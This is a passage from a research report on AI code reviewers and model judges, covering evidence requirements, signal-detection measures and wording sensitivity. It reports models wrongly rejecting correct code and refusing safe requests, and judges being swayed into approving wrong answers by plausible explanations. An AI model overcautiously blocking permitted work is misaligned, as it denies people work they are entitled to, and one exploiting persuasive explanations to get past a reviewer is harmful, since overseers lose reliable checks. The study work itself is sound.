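*Agentic Interpretation* (He, Wang et al., 2026) describes a system that grades evidence in nearly the same three steps. A model investigates a program and files claims about it, and the harness grades each claim. A claim is "filled" if it contains only prose and "cited" if it also names a file and line that exist. It is "witnessed" only if the harness itself has run the code and observed the event, so a model's written report that it reproduced a crash doesn't count.

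Requiring a written reason rules out few false objections, because a model can write a reason for an invented defect as easily as for a real one. But the reason does let a reader notice when an objection is about taste or when the reason contradicts the verdict.

Requiring a pointer rules out objections to things that don't exist, because a script can check that the cited line is in the file or that the quoted requirement appears in the task. But the cited text may not support the objection. In the worked example about product ratings, the reviewer could cite the correct line of division for the false claim that division discards the fraction.

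A test rules out failures that don't happen. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) gives a definition of a counterexample that shows what such a test must do. A claim that a program is correct has the form

$$\text{valid}(x) \Rightarrow \text{right}(x)$$

which means that every input *x* that meets the stated conditions also gives the right result. A counterexample is an input that meets the conditions but gives a wrong result. An empty list is a counterexample for the original `average_rating`, because a product may have no ratings and the function crashes. A list of words also makes it crash, but it isn't a counterexample, since ratings are never words.

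A correct program will still fail its test if the reviewer misreads the requirement and expects the wrong answer. A passing test shows only that the fault didn't occur in that run, so He and colleagues never treat one as proof that a program is sound.

### Asking for reasons and a fix

Jin and Chen ran the most direct test of requiring written reasons. They took more than 700 short Python tasks from three public collections, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, and paired a correct program for each task with a faulty one. Five models judged the programs without running them, under three prompts. The first asked only for a yes or no, and the second also asked for a brief reason. The third asked for a yes or no and, after a no, specific reasons and a corrected program.

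The table shows the results for HumanEval, which has 164 tasks.

| Model | Correct code rejected: verdict only | With reasons | With reasons and fix | Faulty code accepted: verdict only | With reasons | With reasons and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 7.3% | 5.5% |
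| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.7% | 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 14.6% | 4.9% |

GPT-4o changed most. Between the first prompt and the third, its rejections of correct programs rose from 43 to 120, while the faulty programs it accepted fell from 4 to 0. That is about 19 extra false alarms for each missed defect prevented. On MBPP, its rejections of correct programs rose from 35.9 percent to 74.1 percent with reasons and 87.9 percent with reasons and a fix. (The 451 wrongful rejections mentioned earlier come from the third prompt. Reasons alone produced about 380.)

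Other models didn't follow this pattern. Asking Gemini for reasons barely changed its false alarms on any of the three collections, but also asking for a fix raised them. Mistral became more lenient when it had to give reasons, and on HumanEval it accepted more than twice as many faulty programs. On QuixBugs, which has only 40 tasks, the third prompt led Llama to reject 77.5 percent of the correct programs and 70 percent of the faulty ones, so its rejections were no better than chance.

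Claude's increase on HumanEval may not be a real effect. With the third prompt, Claude rejected 36.0 percent of the correct programs in the first experiment and 46.0 percent in a second, described below. That difference is as large as the one between the first and third prompts. GPT-4o's two results were much closer, at 73.2 and 70.7 percent. All five models are also fairly old, and newer ones may respond differently.

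### Stricter or better?

Two of these cases show what happened to discrimination (*d'*) and response bias (*c*), calculated with the formulas given earlier.

| Case | *z*(*H*) | *z*(*FA*) | *d'* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on MBPP, verdict only | 1.509 | 0.215 | 1.29 | −0.86 |
| Claude on MBPP, reasons and fix | 1.604 | 0.313 | 1.29 | −0.96 |
| GPT-4o on HumanEval, verdict only | 1.970 | −0.637 | 2.61 | −0.67 |
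| GPT-4o on HumanEval, reasons and fix | 2.745 | 0.614 | 2.13 | −1.68 |

On MBPP, Claude rejected 93.4 percent of the faulty programs and 58.5 percent of the correct ones when it gave only a verdict. When it also gave reasons and a fix, the rates rose to 94.6 and 62.3 percent. Its ability to tell faulty programs from correct ones stayed the same, but it rejected slightly more of both.

GPT-4o's discrimination appears to have fallen, but this is uncertain. It rejected every faulty program under the third prompt, so the last row of the table depends on the half-hit correction described earlier. To keep its original *d'* of 2.6, GPT-4o would have to miss only about one faulty program in 1,600, and 164 faulty programs are too few to tell whether it does. When the prompt requested reasons but no fix, the same correction gives a *d'* of about 2.5, so requesting reasons alone may not have harmed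 discrimination. The change in bias is much clearer, since *c* would be about −1.3 even if GPT-4o's true miss rate under the third prompt were 2 percent.

Llama's results on HumanEval don't have this ceiling problem. Its *d'* fell from about 0.8 to 0.4 when it had to give reasons, which suggests that asking for reasons made it both stricter and worse at telling correct programs from faulty ones.

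Jin and Chen think that asking a model to justify and repair code leads it to assume the code is faulty. The order of the answer may also matter. Their third prompt asks for the verdict first, so the model writes its reasons too late to change the verdict. The request for reasons can still influence the verdict, because the model reads the whole prompt before answering.

### What the reasons contained

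The reviewers made claims about logic in 48.2 percent of their explanations for wrongful rejections and invented requirements in 14.1 percent. They claimed an error at a boundary, such as a loop that stops one step early, in 13.2 percent and misread the requirement in 11.7 percent.

In the list's logic and boundary claims, 61.4 percent in total, the model says that the program gives a wrong result, so requiring a failing input would test them. Requiring the model to quote the requirement would expose many invented requirements. Misreadings could survive both checks, because the model can quote a real requirement, misunderstand it, and write a test that expects the wrong answer. Jin and Chen suggest asking for the exact requirement and a concrete counterexample, but they didn't test that prompt.

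The closest Jin and Chen have come to testing this is a prompt in an earlier study, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025). It asked models to list everything the requirement obliged the program to do, then mark each obligation as satisfied or not. GPT-4o's acceptance of correct programs rose from 52.4 to 72.0 percent on HumanEval but fell from 63.7 to 48.3 percent on MBPP. A second prompt asked the model to describe what the program should do, describe what it actually does, and compare the two. GPT-4o then accepted 85.4 percent of the correct programs on HumanEval and 68.9 percent on MBPP. But the study contained no faulty programs, so these gains might only mean that the model accepted more programs, whether correct or not.

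In the 2026 study, GPT-4o also checked whether each model's explanation supported its verdict. It found 61 contradictions in its own answers, and in 93 percent of them it had rejected a program that its explanation described as correct. It found 147 in Gemini's answers, and 88 percent of those were the opposite mistake, an approval with an explanation that described a defect.

Having a second model compare each verdict with its reasons could catch such contradictions but would remove few false alarms. GPT-4o wrongly rejected about 1,090 programs under the two prompts that asked for reasons, and at most 57 of those rejections contradicted their own explanations. Most of the other explanations supported the verdict but were wrong about the code.

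A model can also reject a faulty program for the wrong reason. For correct rejections under the third prompt, Jin and Chen compared the models' explanations with the known faults. GPT-4o's explanations described the right symptom, such as wrong output or a crash, in 95 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the collection, but named the right type of bug in only 58 to 71 percent. Gemini did worst, with 38 percent on QuixBugs.

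The symptom scores are less impressive than they look, because "incorrect output" is true of most faulty programs. The bug-type scores may be too harsh. In one example, a digit-counting function stopped its loop when a number reached 12 instead of 0. The model described the bug as missing logic, but the official label was a wrong value, so the explanation counted as a mismatch. The explanation still identified the faulty loop condition and included the fix, continuing the loop to 0, which would have been enough for a programmer to repair the bug.

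### Running the proposed fix

A proposed fix can serve as evidence because a program can run it. When a model rejects a program and supplies a fix, Jin and Chen's filter runs both the original and the fix on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description. The outcome depends on which of the two passes. The examples in the table use the function for average ratings.

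| Original program | Proposed fix | What the filter does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes with the same results | Changes the verdict to approval | The fix guards against a loss of fractions that never happens |
| Passes | Fails | Changes the verdict to approval | The fix removes a necessary check for an empty list |
| Fails | Passes | Keeps the rejection | The original crashes on an empty list, and the fix returns `None` |
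| Fails | Fails | Falls back on the benchmark's tests and asks the model again, up to twice; keeps the rejection if this settles nothing | The original crashes on an empty list, and the fix returns 0 instead of `None` |

The filter greatly reduced wrongful rejections in all three collections. The figures below are averages over the five models.

| Collection | Correct code rejected, before | After | Faulty code accepted, before | After |
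|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8% | 16.3% | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| MBPP | 69.0% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| QuixBugs | 51.0% | 24.0% | 14.5% | 16.5% |

The filter improved discrimination. On HumanEval, it raised *d'* from about 0.7 to 2.1 for Llama and from about 2.2 to 2.8 for GPT-4o. The tests supply information that the model didn't have when it read the code.

But the benchmark's tests nearly give the filter the answers. A correct program in these collections should pass them, so a team that had such tests could run them without asking a model. The wrongful rejections that remain must have other causes, such as an extra test that expects the wrong result or a fix that the filter couldn't use. In practice, a reviewer often has no reference tests for a new feature and would have to rely on tests that a model wrote. Jin and Chen don't report how well the filter works with those alone.

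The filter also acts only on rejections, so it can't catch a defect that the model has missed. It can only increase the number of missed defects, by approving a faulty program that happens to pass the tests. It is therefore puzzling that Gemini's acceptance of faulty programs fell after filtering, from 7.8 to 6.4 percent on HumanEval and from 11.1 to 10.2 percent on MBPP.

Jin and Chen don't explain this, and the filter's rules can't produce it. On HumanEval, the fall amounts to only about two programs. The "before" and "after" figures may come from separate runs in which Gemini gave different verdicts. Some answers may also be missing from the count, since neither 7.8 nor 6.4 percent of 164 programs is a whole number. Either would mean that small changes in the table are partly noise.

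### Making the fault happen

He et al. tested a stricter rule, under which the model had to make the alleged fault occur. They gave GLM-5, an open-weight model, warnings from two static analysers about real Java projects. For each warning, GLM-5 had to write a small program that triggered the fault. The harness ran the program and accepted it only if the fault appeared at the line in the warning.

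GLM-5 reproduced 293 of 475 suspected null dereferences (attempts to use a missing value) and 62 of 117 suspected resource leaks, such as files a program opens but never closes. Nobody knows how many of the remaining warnings were false, because a model may fail to trigger a real fault. A comparison agent with an ordinary command line and the same checks reproduced 253 of the null dereferences and 58 of the leaks, so most of these results probably came from the ability to run code rather than the system for grading evidence.

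To test whether the rule would let false alarms through, He and colleagues used 142 artificial faulty programs and a repaired version of each. GLM-5 reproduced the fault in all the faulty programs and in none of the repaired ones. It submitted attempts for 138 of the repaired programs, but the harness refuted every attempt.

A perfect score on artificial programs doesn't guarantee one on real code. The researchers also wrote two fake crash reports by hand that would have passed the crash check, although no model produced anything similar. A reproduced fault may still be harmless if no real user can reach the faulty line, so reproducing it shows that the objection is true but not that it is important.

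### Approvals that need no evidence

Under Jin and Chen's third prompt, a model that objects must also explain why and write a new program, while a model that approves has nothing more to do. GPT-4o's wrongful rejections nearly tripled, even though the extra work might have discouraged objections. Asking for evidence in a prompt is therefore different from enforcing an evidence requirement, which means discarding unsupported objections after the model has made them.

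Requiring evidence only for objections does nothing to prevent missed defects, even if the requirement is enforced. A model could approve a change after barely reading it and would not have to justify the approval.

In another experiment, He and colleagues put the heavier burden on approval, because models without their system approved almost everything. The task is to predict, without running any code, whether a proposed change will pass its tests. For either verdict, the model must cite code to support its predictions for a sample of the tests. To approve, it must also recheck one of those predictions and account for the tests it hasn't traced.

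The experiment used 64 good and 64 bad changes from a public benchmark. The published scores imply that GLM-5 rejected 10 of the bad changes and 4 of the good ones on its own, and about 28 and 12 with the full system. Its *d'*, which measures discrimination, rose from roughly 0.5 to 0.8, while its *c*, which measures reluctance to reject, fell from 1.3 to 0.5. GLM-5 therefore mostly became more willing to object, and perhaps slightly better at telling bad changes from good ones.

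The extra duties on approval probably contributed to this. A version of the system without them had an *F*<sub>1</sub> score of 0.383 for rejections, compared with 0.543 for the full system. However, that version also kept old tool results in the model's context, which the full system clears, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes.

In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether two changes to the same project would produce the same test results. The model could explore the project's files but not run the code. In one condition, it reasoned freely. In the other, it had to support either answer with evidence by filling in a template that stated what each change did and traced each test through both versions before giving a conclusion. If it concluded that the changes differed, it also had to name a test that would show the difference.

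On 170 difficult pairs of changes, the template improved accuracy from 78.0 to 93.0 percent for equivalent changes and from 78.6 to 82.9 percent for different ones. If a real difference counts as the defect, *d'* rose from about 1.6 to 2.4. In one pair, both changes seemed to print the last two digits of a year, and one of them used `format`, normally a built-in Python function. The model traced the call and found that the project had defined its own `format`, which would crash when given a number.

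The result contrasts sharply with Jin and Chen's. Ugare and Chandra's template puts the evidence before the verdict, so the evidence can change the verdict, and the template applies to both possible answers. Their model could also look up code to check uncertain points. It took about 2.8 times as many steps with the template, and some of the gain may come from that extra work. Nineteen answers were still wrong with the template. In roughly half of those, the model had overlooked a real difference, usually because it hadn't followed every relevant path through the code.

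### When an explanation persuades the judge

If approvals need only a written reason, a convincing one may make matters worse. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models accept or reject right and wrong answers to questions about images. They kept the image, question and answer the same and changed only the explanation that came with the answer.

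| Explanation shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Ordinary justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Explanations made the judges more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. Cai and colleagues treat a correct answer as the signal, but when a wrong answer is the signal, as elsewhere in this report, *c* rose by 0.39 to 0.45, a shift toward approval, with no clear change in *d'*. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so a team that tracked only accuracy would hardly notice the extra missed errors.

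Judges were slightly more likely to reject an answer when its explanation was generic text that didn't support it, and much more likely when the explanation was for a different question. On average, persuasive techniques worked no better than a plain justification. Even on easy questions, which the judges could answer themselves about 93 percent of the time, persuasive explanations reduced their rejection of wrong answers from 84 to 77 percent.

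Two judges didn't follow the general pattern. Explanations had little effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro, while GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when it saw explanations. Cai and colleagues also tried telling judges to be conservative, or to answer the question themselves first. On average, judges rejected more wrong answers with either instruction, but telling them to be conservative raised the rejection rate by 22.7 percentage points for one model and slightly lowered it for another.

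The judges in this study looked at images, so the size of the effect may be different for code. The same risk could arise when a coding model submits a change with an explanation of why it works, and the reviewer reads both. It could also arise when one model raises findings and another decides which to keep, because a plausible reason might lead the second model to keep a false finding. But explanations don't always favour approval. In the restaurant test described earlier, more detailed accounts led to more false alarms.

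### True objections that are hard to prove

Many fair objections can't be backed by a failing test. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), Zhang, Ruan and colleagues tried to turn human reviewers' comments into tests. Each test had to fail on the original change and pass once the programmer addressed the comment.

They began with 1,313 comments, judged 595 specific enough to verify, and wrote tests for 481 of those. They then checked that a coding model could make the requested changes, which left 234 tests. Only 42 of these run the code and check how it behaves. The other 192 inspect the source text, for example to see whether a certain name appears in it.

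One of the comments concerned a database field limited to 200 characters. The reviewer wanted a field type without that limit because somebody might need more space. The resulting test searches the code for the new type's name, so it can confirm that the programmer followed the advice but doesn't show that the old version would ever fail.

If the same share of the 481 tests run the code as of the final 234, about 86 do, equal to 7 percent of the original comments. The remaining 93 percent overstates how much a strict rule would discard, because the original comments included questions and thanks as well as objections. On the other hand, Zhang and colleagues made their tests with access to the corrected code, which a reviewer doesn't have.

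Strict evidence rules can better separate defective changes from sound ones and still let more defects through. Suppose a reviewer raises a correct objection to 60 of 100 defective changes and a false one to 270 of 900 sound changes. The team then decides to count only objections that come with a failing test. The reviewer can write such a test for 36 of its 60 correct objections and, because it misreads the requirement, for 9 of the false ones. Precision rises from 18 to 80 percent and *d'*, which measures the separation, rises from 0.8 to 2.0, but missed defects rise from 40 to 64. The team could post the unproven objections as non-blocking comments to recover the other 24 real findings, but programmers would have to pick them out from 261 false alarms.

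## How much depends on the exact wording of the criteria?

Both the content and the wording of review criteria can change a model's verdicts. OpenAI has tested the effect of adding specific rules. Several research groups have instead reworded instructions while trying to keep their meaning the same.

### OpenAI's test of repository rules

Codex can read review rules from AGENTS.md, a text file in which teams keep instructions for coding agents. Srikanth gives an example from Codex's own code, which sends a notification called `rawResponseItem/completed`. Renaming it `rawResponseItem/done` would stop Codex Cloud, another OpenAI product that listens for the old name, from receiving the notification. The change looks harmless because developers had labeled the notification experimental and the program still compiles. The repository's rule is therefore to look for breaking changes to these notifications,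 "even while experimental".

Without this rule, a model could reason perfectly about the changed line and still approve it, because the diff doesn't show that another product depends on the name.

OpenAI's test cases included known violations of such rules and safe changes that the reviewer should leave alone. Srikanth organises the results around four questions but gives figures only for the first, the coverage result mentioned earlier.

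| Question | What it covers | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Finding the intended violations, even in busy changes with several competing rules | 98% with rules, 58.3% in the baseline |
| Restraint | Leaving clean changes and valid exceptions alone | No figure |
| Retention | Still catching ordinary bugs that no rule mentions | No figure |
| Actionability | Citing the right rule, place and priority | No figure |

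The missing figures would show whether the gain came with more false alarms. Suppose the baseline reviewer objected to 5 percent of clean changes. If the rules had only made it more likely to object, with no change in *d'*, it would have to object to about 58 percent of clean changes to reach 98 percent coverage. A rise that large would be hard to miss, so the rules probably did improve discrimination, though false alarms could still have risen by a smaller amount. OpenAI makes the product and ran the test, and Srikanth doesn't give the number of cases.

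He does report that broad instructions "could easily create noise", both in the test and in OpenAI's internal repositories. Small sets of rules worked better when each set covered a limited part of the code and described a safe alternative. For the notification, the safe alternative is to keep the old name or add a new event alongside it. A reviewer with that information has less reason to object to every change near the notification.

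### What a list of rules can hide

Specific rules may also draw a reviewer's attention away from faults that no rule covers. Most of the evidence comes from people. *Less is More* (2022), a paper on how developers find security holes during code review, cites an earlier finding about participants on HackerOne, a platform where people report vulnerabilities to companies. Those who didn't follow a checklist were 2.92 times as likely to find a new vulnerability. This fits the idea that checklists narrow attention, but people who work without one may also be more experienced.

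According to *Effective Technical Reviews* (2024), a handbook on reviewing, teams keep adding patterns to their checklists and never remove the old ones, until the lists are too long to use. The handbook recommends short lists focused on the risks of the change at hand. For models, Srikanth similarly advises leaving out any rule whose removal would not change the review.

Srikanth suggests that teams test a new rule on a change that breaks it, a safe change that resembles a violation, and an unrelated change. These changes may contain no ordinary bugs, so a reviewer that had stopped looking for them could still pass all three tests. A team could check for this by adding a fourth change with a bug that no rule mentions, and having the reviewer assess it with and without the rules.

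### Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured how often models change their answers when only the wording of an instruction changes. The study tested 25 models from eight developers on 880 items that people had already labeled. For example, one instruction is "Is this statement factually correct?" and the reworded version is "Is the following statement accurate?" Both require a yes or no.

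A model can also change its answer when it sees exactly the same prompt twice. To allow for this, the researchers gave each model both wordings of an instruction and then repeated both. Their main measure is

$$\Delta\text{JSS} = \text{agreement between wordings} - \text{agreement between repeats}$$

where JSS stands for Judge Sensitivity Score, the name they give to the first term. A negative result means that rewording changed more answers than repetition did. The table gives averages over the models that agreed with themselves on at least 90 percent of repeats.

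| Task | Possible answers | Models | Agreement lost to rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate how well a summary holds together | 1 to 5 | 19 | 18.1 points |
| Judge whether a statement is correct | Yes or no | 24 | 5.7 points |
| Choose the better of two responses | A or B | 20 | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | A or B | 24 | 3.4 points |

Bellibatlu and colleagues treat a loss of more than 2 points as large enough to matter. Models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses, and when the analysis accounts for that, only the first two tasks clearly show a loss above 2 points.

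The five-point scale accounts for much of the difference between tasks. When the researchers reduced the ratings to high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the average loss fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. Most disagreements on the full scale were between neighbouring ratings. Severity tiers are also an ordered scale, so small changes in wording may move findings between tiers more often than they change a yes-or-no answer. However, the study did not involve grading code.

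The study includes no OpenAI models. Nobody independent checked that the instructions in each of the 40 pairs mean the same thing, although the researchers print all the wordings so that readers can judge.

### Unstable answers and wrong ones

Agreement between wordings doesn't measure accuracy. A model that gave the same wrong answer to every item would score perfectly.

When two wordings of a yes-or-no question produce opposite answers, one of the answers must be wrong. If the answers disagree on a share *f* of the items, the average error rate over the two wordings is at least *f*/2. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave matching answers on 97.6 percent of the factual statements, so disagreements account for at most 1.2 percentage points of its average error rate. Its accuracy was 96.0 percent, so most of its mistakes were the same under both wordings, and comparing the two could not have revealed them.

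A model that gives different answers when the same prompt is repeated can also seem less sensitive to wording than it is. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on the summary-rating task through a direct connection and again inside an agent harness, the setup many deployed code reviewers use.

| How the model ran | Agreement between repeats | Agreement between wordings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
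| Direct connection | 99.8% | 79.2% | −20.6 points |
| Agent harness | 68.4% | 56.0% | −12.4 points |

The model agreed with itself less often on both measures in the harness, although the last column makes the harness look like an improvement. A team should test its criteria in the harness it plans to use, and check how well repeated runs agree before looking at the difference.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) reports larger effects of wording. When two older OpenAI models compared pairs of answers, switching to an equivalent prompt changed the majority choice in 25 percent of the cases tested. But this part of the study used only 10 questions, with 20 runs for each combination of model and prompt, and Yagubyan deliberately chose answers of similar quality. A majority among 20 runs can easily change by chance when the model has no strong preference.

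### How randomness can hide the effect of wording

*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) separates randomness from wording more carefully. Suppose that two reviewers each approve a change half the time. The first is equally likely to approve or reject it under every wording of its instructions. The second always approves it under half of the wordings and always rejects it under the others. Repeating one prompt reveals only the first reviewer's inconsistency, so detecting the second's requires changing the wording.

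The paper collects over a million judgments from six models on three benchmarks. In most of its experiments, a model compares two answers under many wordings and in both orders, with several calls for each combination. The chance that two such calls disagree then splits into four parts:

$$U_{\text{total}} = U_{\text{wording}} + U_{\text{order}} + U_{\text{interaction}} + U_{\text{call}}$$

The first part comes from the wording, the second from which answer appears first, and the third from differences in the order effect between wordings. The last part is the randomness that remains when the model sees the same prompt again. (A reviewer that judges a single change has no pair of answers to reorder, so the two middle parts would not apply to it.)

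With only a few calls per prompt, some of this randomness looks like an effect of wording. If each of *K* wordings gets *R* calls in each order, the simple estimate of the wording effect is too high on average by

$$\frac{K-1}{2KR}\,U_{\text{call}}$$

Feng and colleagues remove this excess by checking how often separate calls with the same prompt agree. The correction matters most when they change the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. The table shows results for Qwen3.6-27B, with 48 wordings and four calls for each combination.

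| Temperature | Randomness between calls | Simple estimate of wording effect | Excess due to randomness | Corrected wording effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.354 | 0.055 | 0.043 | 0.011 |
| 0 | 0.006 | 0.055 | 0.001 | 0.054 |

Temperature made no difference to the effect of wording on the simple estimate. But the corrected effect was nearly five times as large at temperature 0, even though repeated calls had become almost perfectly consistent. It also rose when the researchers used new items and new wordings. The rise was smaller for Gemma 4, a Google model.

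Lowering the temperature can make a reviewer's verdicts depend more on the wording of the criteria, because there is less randomness to hide the preferences that each wording produces. Suppose that one wording makes a reviewer lean 62 to 38 towards approval, and another makes it lean equally far towards rejection. At temperature 1, it often gives the same verdict under both. At temperature 0.2, the same leanings become about 92 to 8, and near 0 the reviewer approves every time under the first wording and rejects every time under the second.

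A team can't show that its criteria are robust by running the same prompt ten times at temperature 0. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran all but one of their models at that setting, so those models may have been more sensitive to wording than they would be at higher temperatures.

Greater consistency didn't clearly make Qwen more accurate either. Feng and colleagues combined four calls into a vote and counted a choice only if more calls picked it than any other. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced wrong choices by 12.8 percentage points, but two-to-two ties rose from 19.1 to 38.8 percent of votes. Because a tie counted as no decision, the estimated share of correct choices fell by 1.9 points, with an uncertainty range from a fall of 14.4 to a gain of 10.7. Breaking ties with a fair coin instead changed the estimate to a gain of 8.0 points, but its uncertainty range also included zero.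 A team that runs its reviewer several times on each change also needs a rule for split votes.

### Rewriting the policy itself

In these experiments the researchers reworded short instructions. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, reworded a written policy, which is closer to a set of sign-off criteria. Their models read a record of an AI agent's actions and decided whether those actions were safe under the policy. Three people checked each version that was meant to be equivalent and accepted it only if they all agreed that nothing important had changed.

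The table shows how many verdicts changed. The two middle columns exclude the changes expected from repeating the same prompt.

| Model | Same policy repeated | All equivalent rewrites | Exceptions moved to the front | Strict policy made lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | +1.1 | +2.7 | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | +3.6 | +6.4 | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | +3.5 | +9.1 | 70.5% |
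| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | +7.6 | +6.6 | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8 | −0.8 | 59.0% |

Moving the exceptions into their own section at the front had the largest effect on Claude and DeepSeek. Rearranging the sentences had the largest effect on Gemini, at 10.4 percentage points above repetition. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, showed no added instability, but one strong model isn't enough to show that the problem has gone away.

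In Weng and colleagues' tests, making the policy lenient changed between 32 and 71 percent of verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe, while an equivalent rewrite never changed much more than 10 percent beyond the usual noise. These figures don't support their conclusion that models respond about as strongly to rewrites that keep the meaning as to real changes in a policy. A team should therefore settle what its criteria mean before it worries about exact wording. But an extra 9 percent of changed verdicts is still a lot if each one can stop work.

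### Rewriting "block on serious issues"

The annotators in Weng and colleagues' study compared policies on six points: how strongly they are worded, what they cover, what exceptions they make, how much proof they require, what happens by default, and how much risk they tolerate. "Block on serious issues" is strongly worded, but it leaves the other five points largely to the model.

A model reviewer can recognise a fault in a patch and still accept it. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models on patches that looked plausible but were wrong. In one setting, the Haiku model accepted 28 wrong patches, and it had named the defect in 16 of those reviews. The paper doesn't establish why. A clearer rule could help if the model couldn't tell which defects should block a patch, but not if it ignored its own finding.

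A more explicit rule for the shop website in the earlier example might read:

> Withhold approval if the change makes the program crash or give a wrong result in a situation that the requirements allow. If the fault was there before the change, or if you suspect a fault but cannot describe a situation that triggers it, report it in a comment and do not withhold approval for it.

The table applies both versions to four findings from reviews of the site's code.

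| Finding | "Block on serious issues" | Rewritten rule | Deciding part |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new function crashes when a product has no ratings | Depends on whether a rare crash is serious | Withhold approval | Definition |
| The new function crashes on a list of words | Depends on whether any crash is serious | Does not block | Definition, since ratings are never words |
| An older function, which the change doesn't touch, crashes on an empty list | Depends on whether old faults count | Comment only | Exception |
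| The new code might lose ratings, but the reviewer can't say when | Depends on how the model treats doubt | Comment only | Default |

With this definition, the reviewer checks whether the program crashes or gives wrong results, and no longer has to decide how many products without ratings would make the crash serious. But because the definition covers nothing else, a change that exposed customers' email addresses might pass unless the team added disclosure of private data to the definition.

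The exception keeps a programmer from having to repair old code before making an unrelated change, but it also creates a new unclear case. Suppose a change adds a page that calls the older function with an empty list. The fault was there before, but customers can now trigger it. The definition would block the change and the exception would allow it, so the team needs to add "unless the change makes the fault reachable" to the exception.

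The default should reflect which mistake the team would rather make. On the earlier assumptions about time, blocking on a possible 100-minute fault is worthwhile only if the fault is more than 50 percent likely to be real, while for a 1,000-minute fault the threshold is 9 percent. A suspicion with a 25 percent chance of being right should therefore remain a comment if the fault is the 100-minute one and block the merge if it is the 1,000-minute one. For code that takes payments, the team might reverse the default and have a person check each suspicion before the merge.

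A model may still misapply the rewritten rule, for example by describing a situation that it wrongly believes causes a failure, as with the false claim about lost fractions. The position of the exception could also matter, given Weng and colleagues' results. A team can check this by writing a second version with the same meaning, running both versions twice on the same changes, and comparing the verdicts with known answers. If 5 percent of verdicts differ between repeat runs of the same version, Weng and colleagues' formula gives a sample of about 185 changes for an 80 percent chance of detecting a further 5 percentage points of difference due to wording. Detecting a further 3 points would take about 477 changes.

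## Do written criteria reduce errors or only exchange one kind for another?

Written criteria might change only how readily a reviewer objects. A strict instruction would then lead to fewer missed defects but more false alarms, and a lenient one would do the opposite. In signal detection terms, this **exchange hypothesis** is that an instruction changes response bias, *c*, but not discrimination, *d'*.

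Rearranging the formulas for the two measures shows what the hypothesis predicts:

$$z(H) = \frac{d'}{2} - c \qquad\qquad z(FA) = -\frac{d'}{2} - c$$

If *d'* is fixed, a change in *c* moves *z*(*H*) and *z*(*FA*) by the same amount, so the new false-alarm rate predicts the new hit rate. For example, if a reviewer catches 80 percent of defects and rejects 20 percent of clean items, and an instruction lowers its false-alarm rate to 10 percent, it should catch about 66 percent of defects. A hit rate above 66 percent would mean the instruction had improved discrimination, and a lower one would mean it had worsened it.

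Almost any instruction will change *d'* at least slightly. A team needs to know whether the change is large and whether anyone can predict its direction.

### Telling models when to refuse

The most direct test comes from outside code review. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) studied how 13 models decide whether to refuse a user's request. An unsafe request counts as the signal and a refusal as the objection, so refusing a safe request is a false alarm.

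They wrote 72 system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before the user's request, in eight families. Each family has a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification, and three levels of clarity. A vague prompt only names the priority, an explicit one states when it applies, and the third kind also states what to do in unclear cases. Moving from a vague prompt to the third kind is much like replacing "block on serious issues" with a rule that has a definition and a default.

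Greater clarity made models more likely to refuse. The first two columns of figures are averages from the study, and the last two are derived from them for a model with exactly those values.

| Clarity of the prompt | *c* | *d'* | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.51 | 2.36 | 75% | 5% |
| Explicit | 0.44 | 2.35 | 77% | 5% |
| Explicit, with a fallback | 0.36 | 2.41 | 80% | 6% |

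The change in *c*, but not in *d'*, was statistically clear. If *d'* had stayed at 2.36, the shift in *c* would have raised refusals of unsafe requests from 75 to 79 percent, nearly all of the improvement.

Prompt family also affected *c* more than *d'*. Gupta and Tanwisuth measure this with partial eta squared, the share of variation that a factor explains after removing the effects of the other factors, which was .286 for *c* and .080 for *d'*. All 13 models were more inclined to refuse under the "refuse" prompts than under the "answer" prompts, whereas the direction of the difference in *d'* varied by model.

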